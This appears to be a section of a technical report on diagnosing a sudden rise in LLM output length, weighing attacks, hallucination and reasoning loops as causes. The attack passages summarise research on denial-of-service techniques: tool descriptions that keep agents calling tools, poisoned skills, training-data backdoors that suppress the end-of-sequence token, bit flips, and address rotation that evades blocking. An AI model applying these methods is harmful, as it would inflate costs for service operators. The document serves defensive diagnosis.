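An output cap applies to one response, but an agent may produce dozens of responses during a task. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that early research measured single model calls and missed the cost of repeated exchanges between an agent and its tools. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool server keeps the agent calling a tool repeatedly while the final answer stays correct. A single query could generate over 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as normal. The attacker changes only text, such as a tool's description, and uses an automated search to find wording that prolongs the exchange.

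These figures come from an emulator in which the tools returned fixed, artificial results, and the paper cautions that production systems may behave differently. The tests also covered only tasks that normally need one tool and one turn, so the output had a lot of room to grow.

*SkillBloat* (2026) tested poisoned skills in coding agents. The best attacks increased total token use by an average of 5.42 to 10.15 times across four combinations of agent and model, and by 75.86 times in the most extreme task. With Codex running GPT-5.5, the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Total token use includes input tokens, so part of the increase in tokens would not appear in output length. Limiting output reduced the effect but also stopped some tasks from finishing.

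An operator who tracks only the mean length per response can miss an attack that makes an agent call the model more often. If the agent makes 100 calls per task instead of five, and each call generates 300 tokens, its output per task rises from 1,500 tokens to 30,000 but the mean stays at 300. Calls per task and tokens per task both increase by a factor of 20.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can train the model to produce excessively long output. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoned examples taught a model never to generate the end-of-sequence token when a particular trigger appeared in the input. The attack worked every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and it still worked after later safety training. Another attack, BitHydra, changed one to four bits in a model's stored parameters, which made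 the model write until it hit an external limit, whatever the user asked.

An operator could mistake either attack for an ordinary model change, because the jump would begin when the tampered model went into service, as it would with a wordier version. With a trigger, only requests that contain it get long responses, while a tampered parameter affects every request. Going back to the old model would end the jump in both cases, so a rollback alone can't show whether the new model is poisoned or only badly configured.

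### What the reported factors mean

A reported increase such as "31 times longer" can depend as much on the test as on the attack. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack runs to the output limit, the reported factor mostly reflects the ratio of that limit to the normal length. In the hypothetical service, a response that hits the cap is 8,000 / 300 ≈ 27 times longer than average. If the operator doubled the cap, the same prompt could produce a response 53 times longer than average. At the original cap, the factor is 40 relative to the service's short answers, which average 200 tokens, and about 11 relative to its reports, which average 700.

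Results also vary with who runs the test. Three of the attacks did much worse when a different group of researchers tried them.

| Attack | Increase reported for the original attack | Increase in another group's test |
|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | 2 to 13 times | 1.3 to 3.4 times on GSM8K, in Miao and colleagues |
| OverThink | 13 and 46 times on o1 | 0.8 to 3.4 times on GSM8K, in Miao and colleagues |
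| ReasoningBomb | 6 to 7 times | 1.12 times on o1, in Kumar and colleagues |

The results aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differ. Each group also had a reason to tune its own attack more carefully than its rivals'. An operator can't use any of these factors to predict the effect on its own service, but the retests suggest that an attack that works on one model can fail on another.

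The number of added tokens is more useful than the factor for explaining a jump. If a decoy added as many tokens to each response in the hypothetical service as it did on o1, 820 to 910 affected responses a day would add 6 million tokens. At GPT-5's increase on FreshQA, about 3,050 tokens per response, it would take nearly 2,000 responses. Attacked responses on o1 averaged about 7,200 to 7,500 tokens, which is below the cap of 8,000, so a cap-saturation rate close to zero doesn't rule out an attack.

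### The pattern an attack predicts

If an attack caused the jump, the requests that produced the extra tokens should have something in common. In a direct attack, they could come from one account or a group of new accounts, or share a kind of prompt. In an indirect attack, they may come from unrelated accounts, but they should have retrieved the same document or used the same tool or skill.

Suppose 1,000 of the day's 50,000 requests retrieved a certain document, and 700 of these reached the cap. Among the other 49,000 requests, only 80 did. The rate is 70% with the document and 0.16% without it, which is a very good reason to read the document. It may still be harmless, for example if it is a long price list that users ask the service to reproduce.

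An indirect attack should also begin when the poisoned text first becomes available to the service, so the operator can compare the start of the jump with the date it added or updated the document. According to Gu and colleagues, an attack through a prompt or retrieved document stops affecting the output when that input is gone. If the jump continues after the operator removes the document, the document was not the whole cause.

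If responses to every kind of request have grown longer, that is strong evidence against an attack by a few users. To raise the hypothetical service's median from 210 to 290 tokens, an attacker would have to make about a quarter of all responses very long. That is conceivable if the planted text is in a document that the service retrieves for many requests, or if the model is poisoned. Otherwise, a new model or setting is a much better explanation.

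Finding no single suspicious account is weaker evidence against an attack, because an attacker can spread requests out. Miao and colleagues tested this on an emulated service, which averaged 2.2 simultaneous requests without an attack and 17.4 with one. Blocking the attacker's internet address reduced the average to 7.4, but it was 19.3 when the attacker kept changing addresses. Limiting each user's request rate barely helped, with an average of 16.4.

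Attack prompts don't have to resemble each other, either. Liu and colleagues found that their puzzle writer at first kept producing nearly the same puzzle, so they rewarded it for variety. The average similarity between puzzles then fell from 0.99 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. They also trained it to aim for a predicted response length, so it didn't have to wait for thousands of long responses from the target. An operator therefore may not find a period of failed attempts in the logs before the jump.

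A concentrated increase in output length doesn't prove hostile intent. A large customer that starts asking for longer reports can produce the same pattern across accounts, and a badly written tool can accidentally keep an agent running. Instructions planted in a document, or a group of new accounts sending puzzles that take many tokens to solve and are unrelated to the service's purpose, are much better evidence of an attack.

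The numbers above come from researchers' tests on benchmark questions, emulated agents and servers under their own control. These tests show that an attack can cause a jump, but not whether anyone has used these methods against a production service, or how often attackers try. To illustrate the cost of long conversations, Liu and colleagues cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that polite and wordy ChatGPT users cost the company "tens of millions of dollars", but that remark was about ordinary users rather than attackers.

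## Hallucination as the cause

Output can also get longer when a model no longer has the information it needs. Suppose the document search behind the hypothetical service fails overnight. Users send the same questions as before, but the model has to answer without the documents. It may guess, and it may pad each guess with restated questions, qualifications and lists of possible answers. Responses then become longer and less accurate on the same night, although nobody has attacked the service or deployed a change.

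Uncertainty may make a model write more, in which case the conditions that lead to hallucination can cause a jump in length. This is easy to confuse with the possibility that writing more makes a model produce more errors. The false statements would then be a result of the jump, and the operator would still have to find out why the model is writing more.

### Uncertainty that adds words

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) use the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model is asked for a concise answer but gives one that could be shorter without losing meaning. They compare this to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

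The researchers tested 14 models on five datasets, four of which required finding an answer in a long text. They kept only questions with a correct answer of one to three tokens, told the models to answer with a single phrase if possible, and counted every response of more than three tokens as verbose. Every model gave some verbose responses on every dataset. The study's best-known figure, a 50.4% rate of verbose responses attributed to GPT-4, is GPT-4o's result on one dataset, NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts. GPT-4o averaged 29.4% across the five datasets, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, 13.6%.

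Some of the verbose answers look like evasion. One model answered "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset; the correct answer was 3029. Another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear; the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other responses repeated the question or added details and formatting.

Verbose answers were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the correct answer's tokens that appear in the response. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, Llama 3 70B had a recall of 55.8% when it was concise and 28.2% when it was verbose. This gap of 27.6 percentage points was the largest in the study. The average gap for all 14 models was 20.3 points on Qasper and 12.1 across the five datasets. Extra words can't lower recall, so the gap isn't a penalty for length. In a few cases, recall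 was higher when the model was verbose, including by 9.4 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA.

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in three open models by how improbable their generated tokens were, and in a commercial model by how much its answers varied when it was asked the same question several times. Uncertainty was higher in all four models when their responses were longer. The researchers suggest that this begins with the first token. When a model has learned the answer, a token from that answer is clearly more probable than the others. When it hasn't, the probabilities are more even, and the model may generate a safe token that adds little information, such as the start of a restated question. A sentence usually can't end there, so the model has to keep writing.

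This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is a comparison of a few examples. Later work suggests the effect is weak. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's confidence in its first token and the length of its answer, for three models on two sets of trivia questions. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.25, so less confident answers tended to be longer, but confidence accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in length. Controlling for whether the answer was correct nearly eliminated the correlation on one of the sets, PopQA.

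Models also often guess without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. When a question left out information the model needed, only 5.7% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

Models can also pad answers in which they have high confidence. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) includes questions that need only a short answer, and many models still added context, qualifiers or restatements. The paper cites earlier evidence that training on people's preferences can reward responses that merely look thorough. Padding in the longer responses may therefore come from a new model's style.

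None of these studies shows that uncertainty can add hundreds of tokens to a response. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply of four or more tokens as verbose, such as "Pistacia has more species". In a test with longer text, they asked two models to reason in steps of fewer than ten tokens. On exam questions from MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall was 81.0% when it kept to the limit and 56.4% when it didn't. However, they counted a response as verbose if even one step was too long, whatever the response's total length.

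### Length that adds errors

The evidence that writing more causes errors is stronger, because researchers have deliberately varied the length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, each at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. Factual precision, the share of claims that sources support, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

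Most of the extra text was still true. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the last 400 words of a 500-word biography had a precision of about

(500 × 0.905 − 100 × 0.945) / 400 = 89.5%.

About one in ten of the added claims was therefore false, compared with one in 18 in the short version. The total number of false claims grows much faster, because a longer biography contains more claims and a larger share of them are false. By the same arithmetic, a 500-word biography contains eight to nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

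The researchers tested three possible reasons for the decline in precision.

The first explanation was that one error leads to more. False claims tended to follow each other, but the correlation between neighbouring claims was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for claims further apart. The researchers also put errors into the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, while precision across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

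Another possibility was that a model becomes less accurate simply because it has already written a lot. In a test of this, GPT-4o wrote a section about a person's early life, followed by 200 words about their career, and only the career section was checked for accuracy. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 points higher when the model wrote about two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.4% with two topics and 82.5% with one. The researchers conclude that running out of facts is the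 main cause. They tested only GPT-4o and could not observe the model's knowledge directly, but the result fits the other two tests well.

Any change that makes responses wordier can also make them less accurate. If a new system prompt asks for more detail, false claims will probably increase as soon as it is deployed. Finding those claims in the longer responses therefore doesn't show that hallucination caused the jump in length.

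It also matters whether researchers count false claims or responses that contain one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. That looks like a dramatic loss of accuracy, but it could happen with none at all. If each claim has the same independent probability p of being false, a response with n claims contains at least one false claim with probability

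1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The share of responses with at least one hallucination can rise from 27% among the shortest responses to 1 − 0.73⁶ = 85% among the longest, even if each claim is just as reliable, if the longest responses contain six times as many claims.

### Answer length as a hallucination detector

Length can still be a useful sign of hallucination, whichever causes the other. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared simple measures of answer length with more elaborate detectors, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. It scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives average scores over the three datasets.

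| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers to the same question | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between those answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own tokens) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states differ between answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

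For Mistral, average length did better than perplexity and Eigenscore and nearly as well as semantic entropy. For Llama, the more elaborate methods did slightly better than average length. But an operator normally has only one response to each request, so the first row is the relevant one. A score of 0.67 to 0.69 means the longer answer is the hallucinated one in about two out of three pairs.

Length detected hallucinations this well partly because of the type of question. The prompts asked for brief answers, and the models saw five examples of the expected format. A correct answer to a trivia question is often just a name or a date, so a long answer suggests that something has gone wrong. The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations. A sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is longer than a name, so some of the hallucinations that length detected may have been honest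 refusals. On a service that writes reports, correct responses can also be long, so length loses this advantage.

A separate experiment shows how the grading method can create a link between length and error. The researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims, and graded the answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. On NQ-Open, an AUROC of 0.852 rose to 0.964 after four repetitions. The scores in the table don't depend on word overlap, because a language model judged those answers. But an operator who grades responses against short reference answers could create the same link.

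Length is also useless for predicting hallucination when all the responses are about equally long. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. Length predicted hallucination with a score of 0.782 overall, but on targeted questions with short answers the score was 0.449, slightly worse than chance.

### Wrong answers and long reasoning

Reasoning models often use more tokens when they get an answer wrong. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on medical questions in reasoning models of different sizes and from different companies. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 responses by a small Nemotron model to competition maths problems and found that accuracy fell steadily as length increased. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. On the HallusionBench benchmark, a Qwen model reasoned for an average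 of 323 tokens before wrongly answering yes, compared with 176 before correctly answering yes.

The pattern also appears in models that weren't trained to reason. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length separated right from wrong answers on a set of maths problems with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, much better than for trivia. The highest score came from Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning training. However, the paper calls length the least portable signal it measured, because the relationship changes from one set of questions to another. Singal likewise found that a length threshold chosen on one benchmark did not carry over to another.

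Warner and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Wrong answers took more tokens than right ones at each level, but higher effort produced both more tokens and better scores on almost all of the benchmarks. This is a good reason not to blame the extra reasoning for the errors. The most likely explanation is that hard questions make a model reason for longer and also make it more likely to fail.

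Results differ for questions that depend on remembering a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers was 25 percentage points higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort. At low effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% of the questions it newly got wrong.

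In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a researcher received an honour. At low reasoning effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Raising the effort both lengthened the reasoning and led the model to give a false answer instead of declining.

More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning on SimpleQA grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, its share of wrong answers fell by over 12 percentage points. In 88.8% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead of finding the right one. For most of the 14 models, extra reasoning had no consistent effect on accuracy.

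If the provider raised the default reasoning effort, output length and the number of false answers could rise together. An operator who noticed the false answers first might blame hallucination for the longer output, when the changed setting had caused both.

### Inferring hallucination from a jump

Uncertainty could explain the jump in the hypothetical service only if it affected a very large share of responses. If it added 200 tokens to each affected answer, doubling the length of an average short answer, it would have to affect 30,000 responses, or 60% of the day's traffic, to produce 6 million extra tokens. If it affected a smaller share, each response would have to grow by even more, and nothing in the research on verbosity compensation suggests an effect of that size.

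A sudden jump also needs a sudden change to explain it. If the model, the documents and the mix of questions all stay the same, there is no obvious reason for the model to become less certain in 60% of its responses overnight. A failed document search could explain it, as could a new model with gaps in its knowledge or a sudden increase in questions about a recent event. In those cases hallucination may have contributed to the jump, but the operator has to fix the search, the model or the missing information.

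If uncertainty added 200 tokens to 60% of responses, chosen at random, the median would rise from 210 to about 360 tokens, and hardly any responses would reach the cap. An operator could easily mistake that pattern for a model that had become wordier in general. The best clue would be that the extra length is concentrated in responses to questions the model no longer has the material to answer.

Harder questions can raise both length and error rate without any change in how the model behaves. Suppose 5% of the service's short answers and 30% of its reports contain a false claim. If 80% of responses are short answers and 20% are reports, 10% of all responses contain a false claim. If users then ask for more reports, so that reports make up 44% of responses, the mean length rises from 300 to 420 tokens and the share with a false claim rises to 16%. Both increases come from the change in mix,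 since short answers and reports are each as long and as reliable as before.

Checking only long responses for hallucination is also risky, because many false answers are short. A wrong date takes about as many tokens as the right one. In *HalluCXR*, 59.1% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 34.6% of the next fifth, partly because one model gave short, unreliable answers. Singal found that InternVL3, which reasons on only some questions, had a false-positive rate of 13.1% when it didn't reason and 6.0% when it did.

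Longer output can be a sign of more caution. On POPE, a test of whether an object appears in a picture, Singal's Qwen model reasoned for an average of 60 tokens before a correct yes and 74 before a wrong one. It used 124 when it reasoned but didn't commit to an answer. An operator might mistake those longer responses for hallucinations when the model was declining to guess.

### Checking claims in a sample

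An operator can test for hallucination by fact-checking the responses. The tool that Zhao and colleagues built to check their biographies is a useful starting point. It uses a language model to split each response into short statements that each contain one fact, then compares each statement with a relevant Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a statement, the tool rewrites the statement to make sense on its own (replacing "the film" with the film's title, for example), runs one Google search and compares the statement with the results. A statement that fails both checks counts as an error.

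On 786 statements, the tool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time. FActScore, an older method that uses only one Wikipedia page, agreed 70.0% of the time. SAFE, which searches Google several times for each statement, agreed 84.5% of the time and cost about seven times as much as the tool. The tool took about 7 minutes and cost $0.067 per response, so checking 400 responses one after another costs about $27 and takes 48 hours.

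In general, the operator should check a response's claims against the documents and tool results the model had when it answered, and use a separate source to establish whether the claims are true. Wikipedia is the wrong source for many services. If a response says that a customer's parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday, for example, the operator has to compare it with the order record. A claim can match the document and still be false because the document is out of date, in which case the problem is in the documents and the model has not invented anything. Both checks require the operator to have stored the text of the responses and documents.

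The sample should be random and include responses from before the jump. Choosing the longest responses would make the link between length and error look stronger than it is. The operator should also sample short answers and reports separately. In the example with more reports, the error rates would stay at 5% and 30%, which would show that the mix of requests had changed and the model had not. Whoever checks the claims shouldn't know which day a response comes from.

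A few hundred responses are enough to detect a large effect. Suppose uncertainty affects 60% of responses and makes each one 20 percentage points more likely to contain a false claim (the 20 points are loosely based on the average recall gap on Qasper). The share of all responses containing a false claim would then rise by 12 points, for example from 10% to 22%. With 200 responses from each day, the 95% confidence interval for that increase would run from about 5 to 19 points. If the share rose only from 10% to 16%, the interval would run from about −1 to 13 points, and the operator would need a larger sample to be sure there was any increase.

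The checker's mistakes can also create a false link between hallucination and length. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of true statements. A response with 10 true statements then has a 40% chance of at least one false flag, and a response with 14 has a 51% chance. A 40% jump in length would therefore seem to increase hallucination even if every statement were true. The operator can reduce this problem by comparing the share of unsupported statements instead of the share of responses with at least one, and by having a person read the flagged statements.

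Finally, the operator can check how much of the added text is unsupported. About one in ten of the claims GPT-4o added to the biographies was false because it had to write more, so a similar share in the service's longer responses would be no reason to blame hallucination. Hallucination is a much more likely cause if most of the added text consists of invented details or lists of guesses, and the same types of question got short, supported answers the day before. The operator should then check what information the model received for those questions, starting with whether the document search returned anything.

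## Reasoning loops as the cause

A reasoning loop can add thousands of tokens to a single response. Once a model starts repeating itself, it may never generate the end-of-sequence token, so the response continues until it reaches the output cap. As with attacks, loops would be enough to explain the jump in the hypothetical service if they made 1.6% of its responses reach the cap.

### Repetition, rewording and overthinking

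People use the word "loop" for several behaviours that lengthen output in different ways.

| Behaviour | What the text looks like | Where the extra tokens appear |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The same sentence or digits over and over | In single responses, usually up to the cap |
| Repeated steps in new words | The same argument, reworded, reaching the same dead end | In single responses, sometimes turning into exact repetition |
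| Long reasoning without repetition | New checks, doubts and approaches | In single responses, many of which end by themselves |
| Repeated tool calls | The same search or command with the same result | Across many responses of ordinary length |

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as a persistent loop only if its text keeps recurring and it reaches the cap. The wording can change slightly as long as the pattern continues. A response that repeats an equation and then finishes normally doesn't count. The paper has a separate label for responses that keep reconsidering an answer without getting stuck on the same text.

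Loops can also be defined by the model's steps, regardless of wording. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a model loops if it repeatedly resumes from a step it has already rejected. By this definition, 83% of one small model's failed attempts at AIME 2025, an American maths competition, contained a loop when the model always picked the most probable token, compared with 48% when it picked tokens partly at random. For a larger model, the shares were 52% and 38%.

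Long reasoning that adds little is often called overthinking, whether or not it repeats. In the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy tends to rise with reasoning length up to a point and then fall. A common problem is that the model reaches a correct answer but doesn't recognise that it is correct, so it keeps checking. If a question lacks necessary information, a model may notice the gap early and still speculate at length about what the user meant.

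Overthinking without repetition can explain a moderate increase in length. *Know When to Stop* cites research in which suppressing self-checks that rarely caught errors cut token use by 20.3%. Adding such checks to every response would therefore increase length by about 25% (1 / (1 − 0.203) − 1). An instruction to double-check everything could account for much of the 40% increase in the hypothetical service.

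Exact repetition also happens outside reasoning, and it can happen without anyone attacking the service. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) is a first-hand account of a system that used a language model to interpret code in batches. The model repeated itself without stopping when it wrote business rules, analysed which methods call each other, and generated diagrams in PlantUML, a text format. The repetition slowed the system badly and could stall it.

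### Small models that loop more than their teachers

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable one.

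The researchers counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature zero.

| Model | Share of responses that looped at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 54% |
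| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Developers trained the OpenThinker3 models on reasoning that QwQ-32B had written, a method called distillation. The smallest OpenThinker3 model loops in 30% of its responses, but would loop in 4% if it had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the model learned some steps badly, and that these errors are a key cause of looping.

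Most models looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems for each model by how often it solved them at a temperature of 0.8. At temperature zero, the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer, started to present it, and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Because they solved easy problems more often, they reached the stage where this loop occurs more often on those problems.

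### Why a model chooses the step that goes nowhere

A model can prefer a useless step even if its training text usually contained the useful one. Suppose that, at some point in a proof, the training text takes the useful next step with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. Restating a fact is easy to learn. The useful step is different in every proof, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps is the right one. Pipis and colleagues prove that the best such a student can do is give each of the n steps a probability of

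(1 − p) / n,

while the easy step keeps its full probability p.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the useful step a probability of 0.7 and the easy step 0.3. The student also gives the easy step 0.3, but gives each possible useful step only 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. At temperature zero, the student therefore restates the fact, returns to the same decision and restates it again. Confusion between three steps is enough to cause this, because 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.23 is also below 0.3.

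A higher temperature lets the student escape the loop. If it picks each step according to these probabilities, the chance that it restates the fact 20 times in a row is 0.3²⁰, or less than 1 in 10 billion. But the response stays long because the student still gives the right step a probability of only 0.14. If it can return to the decision after a mistake, it needs an average of 1 / 0.14 ≈ 7 attempts to pick the right step, compared with 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 for a student that had learned the step properly.

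Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small model to find routes through artificial graphs. At a temperature of 1, its routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. (These are the corrected figures, because an earlier version of the paper contained an error in the graph experiments.) The OpenThinker3 models also wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, where most of the looping had stopped.

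Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another graph experiment, five routes were equally good guesses, so a perfect learner would give each a probability of 0.2. The trained model was slightly off and tended to favour the same route each time it returned to the junction, with its first choice unchanged on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature zero, it took its most frequent route almost 12 times on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Sampling with a little randomness raised accuracy to about 99% and made its routes as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the model's errors are small, but only partly when they are large.

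OpenThinker3 fell into a loop while trying to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake at least five more times. It repeated the same steps in different words. Later it repeated a single line of sums until the end of the output.

Repetition also reinforces itself. As the loop continued, the model's probability for its next token rose towards 1, which made escape less likely. The text already written can cause a better model to get stuck too. QwQ-32B recovered in all five attempts when the researchers gave it the problem and OpenThinker3's text up to the first contradiction, but it got stuck in all five when they gave it the text up to the start of the final loop.

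### LoopBench and early warnings

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to cause loops. The tasks are of seven types, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles about who is lying. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops were common mainly in models trained to reason.

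LoopBench's tasks caused far more loops than ordinary hard questions. At a medium temperature, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model looped on 62% of LoopBench and 7% of AIME 2025. Its rate on LoopBench was 92% at the lowest temperature and 19% at the highest. Phi-4-reasoning hardly benefited, with rates of 53%, 41% and 48% as the temperature increased, so raising the temperature doesn't work for every model.

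Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count any repeating run of more than 500 tokens of digits as a numerical loop, reasoning that no task requires more than 500 digits. But one of their sample tasks is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If each digit is a separate token, that answer would count as a loop.

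The researchers also report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The researchers' figures are more mixed. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, the looping rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stays between 27% and 31%. Larger models seem to loop less within some families, but an operator can't assume that a larger model from a different family will too.

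Statement loops often begin with a burst of words such as "But" and "Wait" as the model tries unsuccessfully to correct itself. It then restates the same ideas in different sentences before repeating them word for word. Duan and colleagues attribute the later repetition to the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. These weights form a V shape, high for the very beginning of the text and roughly the last 128 tokens, and low in between. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, the next token depends mostly on repeated text. This explanation fits the self-reinforcement that Pipis and colleagues observed, but it rests mainly on measurements of two models.

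Because rewording comes before exact repetition, it may be possible to predict a statement loop. Duan and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. After each sentence, a simple classifier reads the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) and gives a score x, which is higher if the model seems to be entering a loop.
2. The method subtracts r, the average score for normal reasoning, and adds the result to a running total S. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero: S = max(0, previous S + x − r).
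3. If S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, the method raises an alarm.

One suspicious sentence has little effect on the total, but a run of them raises it. In tests on eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens in advance. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

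Those false alarms would be a serious problem in production. The test sets had roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses, whereas at most 1.6% of responses loop in the hypothetical service. With a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 24%, the method would catch about 580 of the 780 loops but wrongly flag about 11,800 normal responses, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. Ordinary questions might cause fewer false alarms than LoopBench, but the researchers didn't test that.

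An early warning is more useful if the response to it is mild. Duan and colleagues responded by inserting a line telling the model to conclude and answer. When they did this at the early warning, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finished its reasoning, though not necessarily with the right answer, in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they waited for the repetition to appear.

### Commercial models

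There is little evidence about current commercial models. Pipis and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their highest looping rates are for temperature zero, which many providers advise against for reasoning models. Duan and colleagues tested commercial models, but the ones from Anthropic and Google (Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are now several versions old, and none of OpenAI's commercial models were included.

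With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. The other commercial models looped on 12% to 23%. Most of these loops were numerical, and some may have been correct answers, like the 700 zeros. Neither Claude nor Gemini looped on more ordinary questions, 30 from AIME 2025 and 200 from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test.

Finding no loops in a test is reassuring but doesn't rule them out as the cause of a jump. If a model loops on none of 230 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 1.3% (with 95% confidence), which is close to the 1.6% that would explain the jump in the hypothetical service. The same mechanisms could also affect commercial models, since any model can have steps it hasn't learned well. Still, an operator that runs a small distilled model on its own servers, especially at a low temperature, has much better reason to suspect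 loops than one that uses the newest Claude or GPT model through an API.

### Agents that repeat a tool call

An agent can loop even when each response is short and sensible. It might search for a file, find nothing, and search for the same file again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes this to a fault in the program around the model. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a path that keeps triggering costly actions without an effective limit. In one example, the program calls the model, runs a web search if the model requests one, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The process ends only when the model stops requesting searches.

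Input tokens can grow much faster than output tokens in such a loop, because the program resends the whole conversation each round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation and the model writes 300 of them, 100 rounds use about 5 million input tokens but only 30,000 output tokens.

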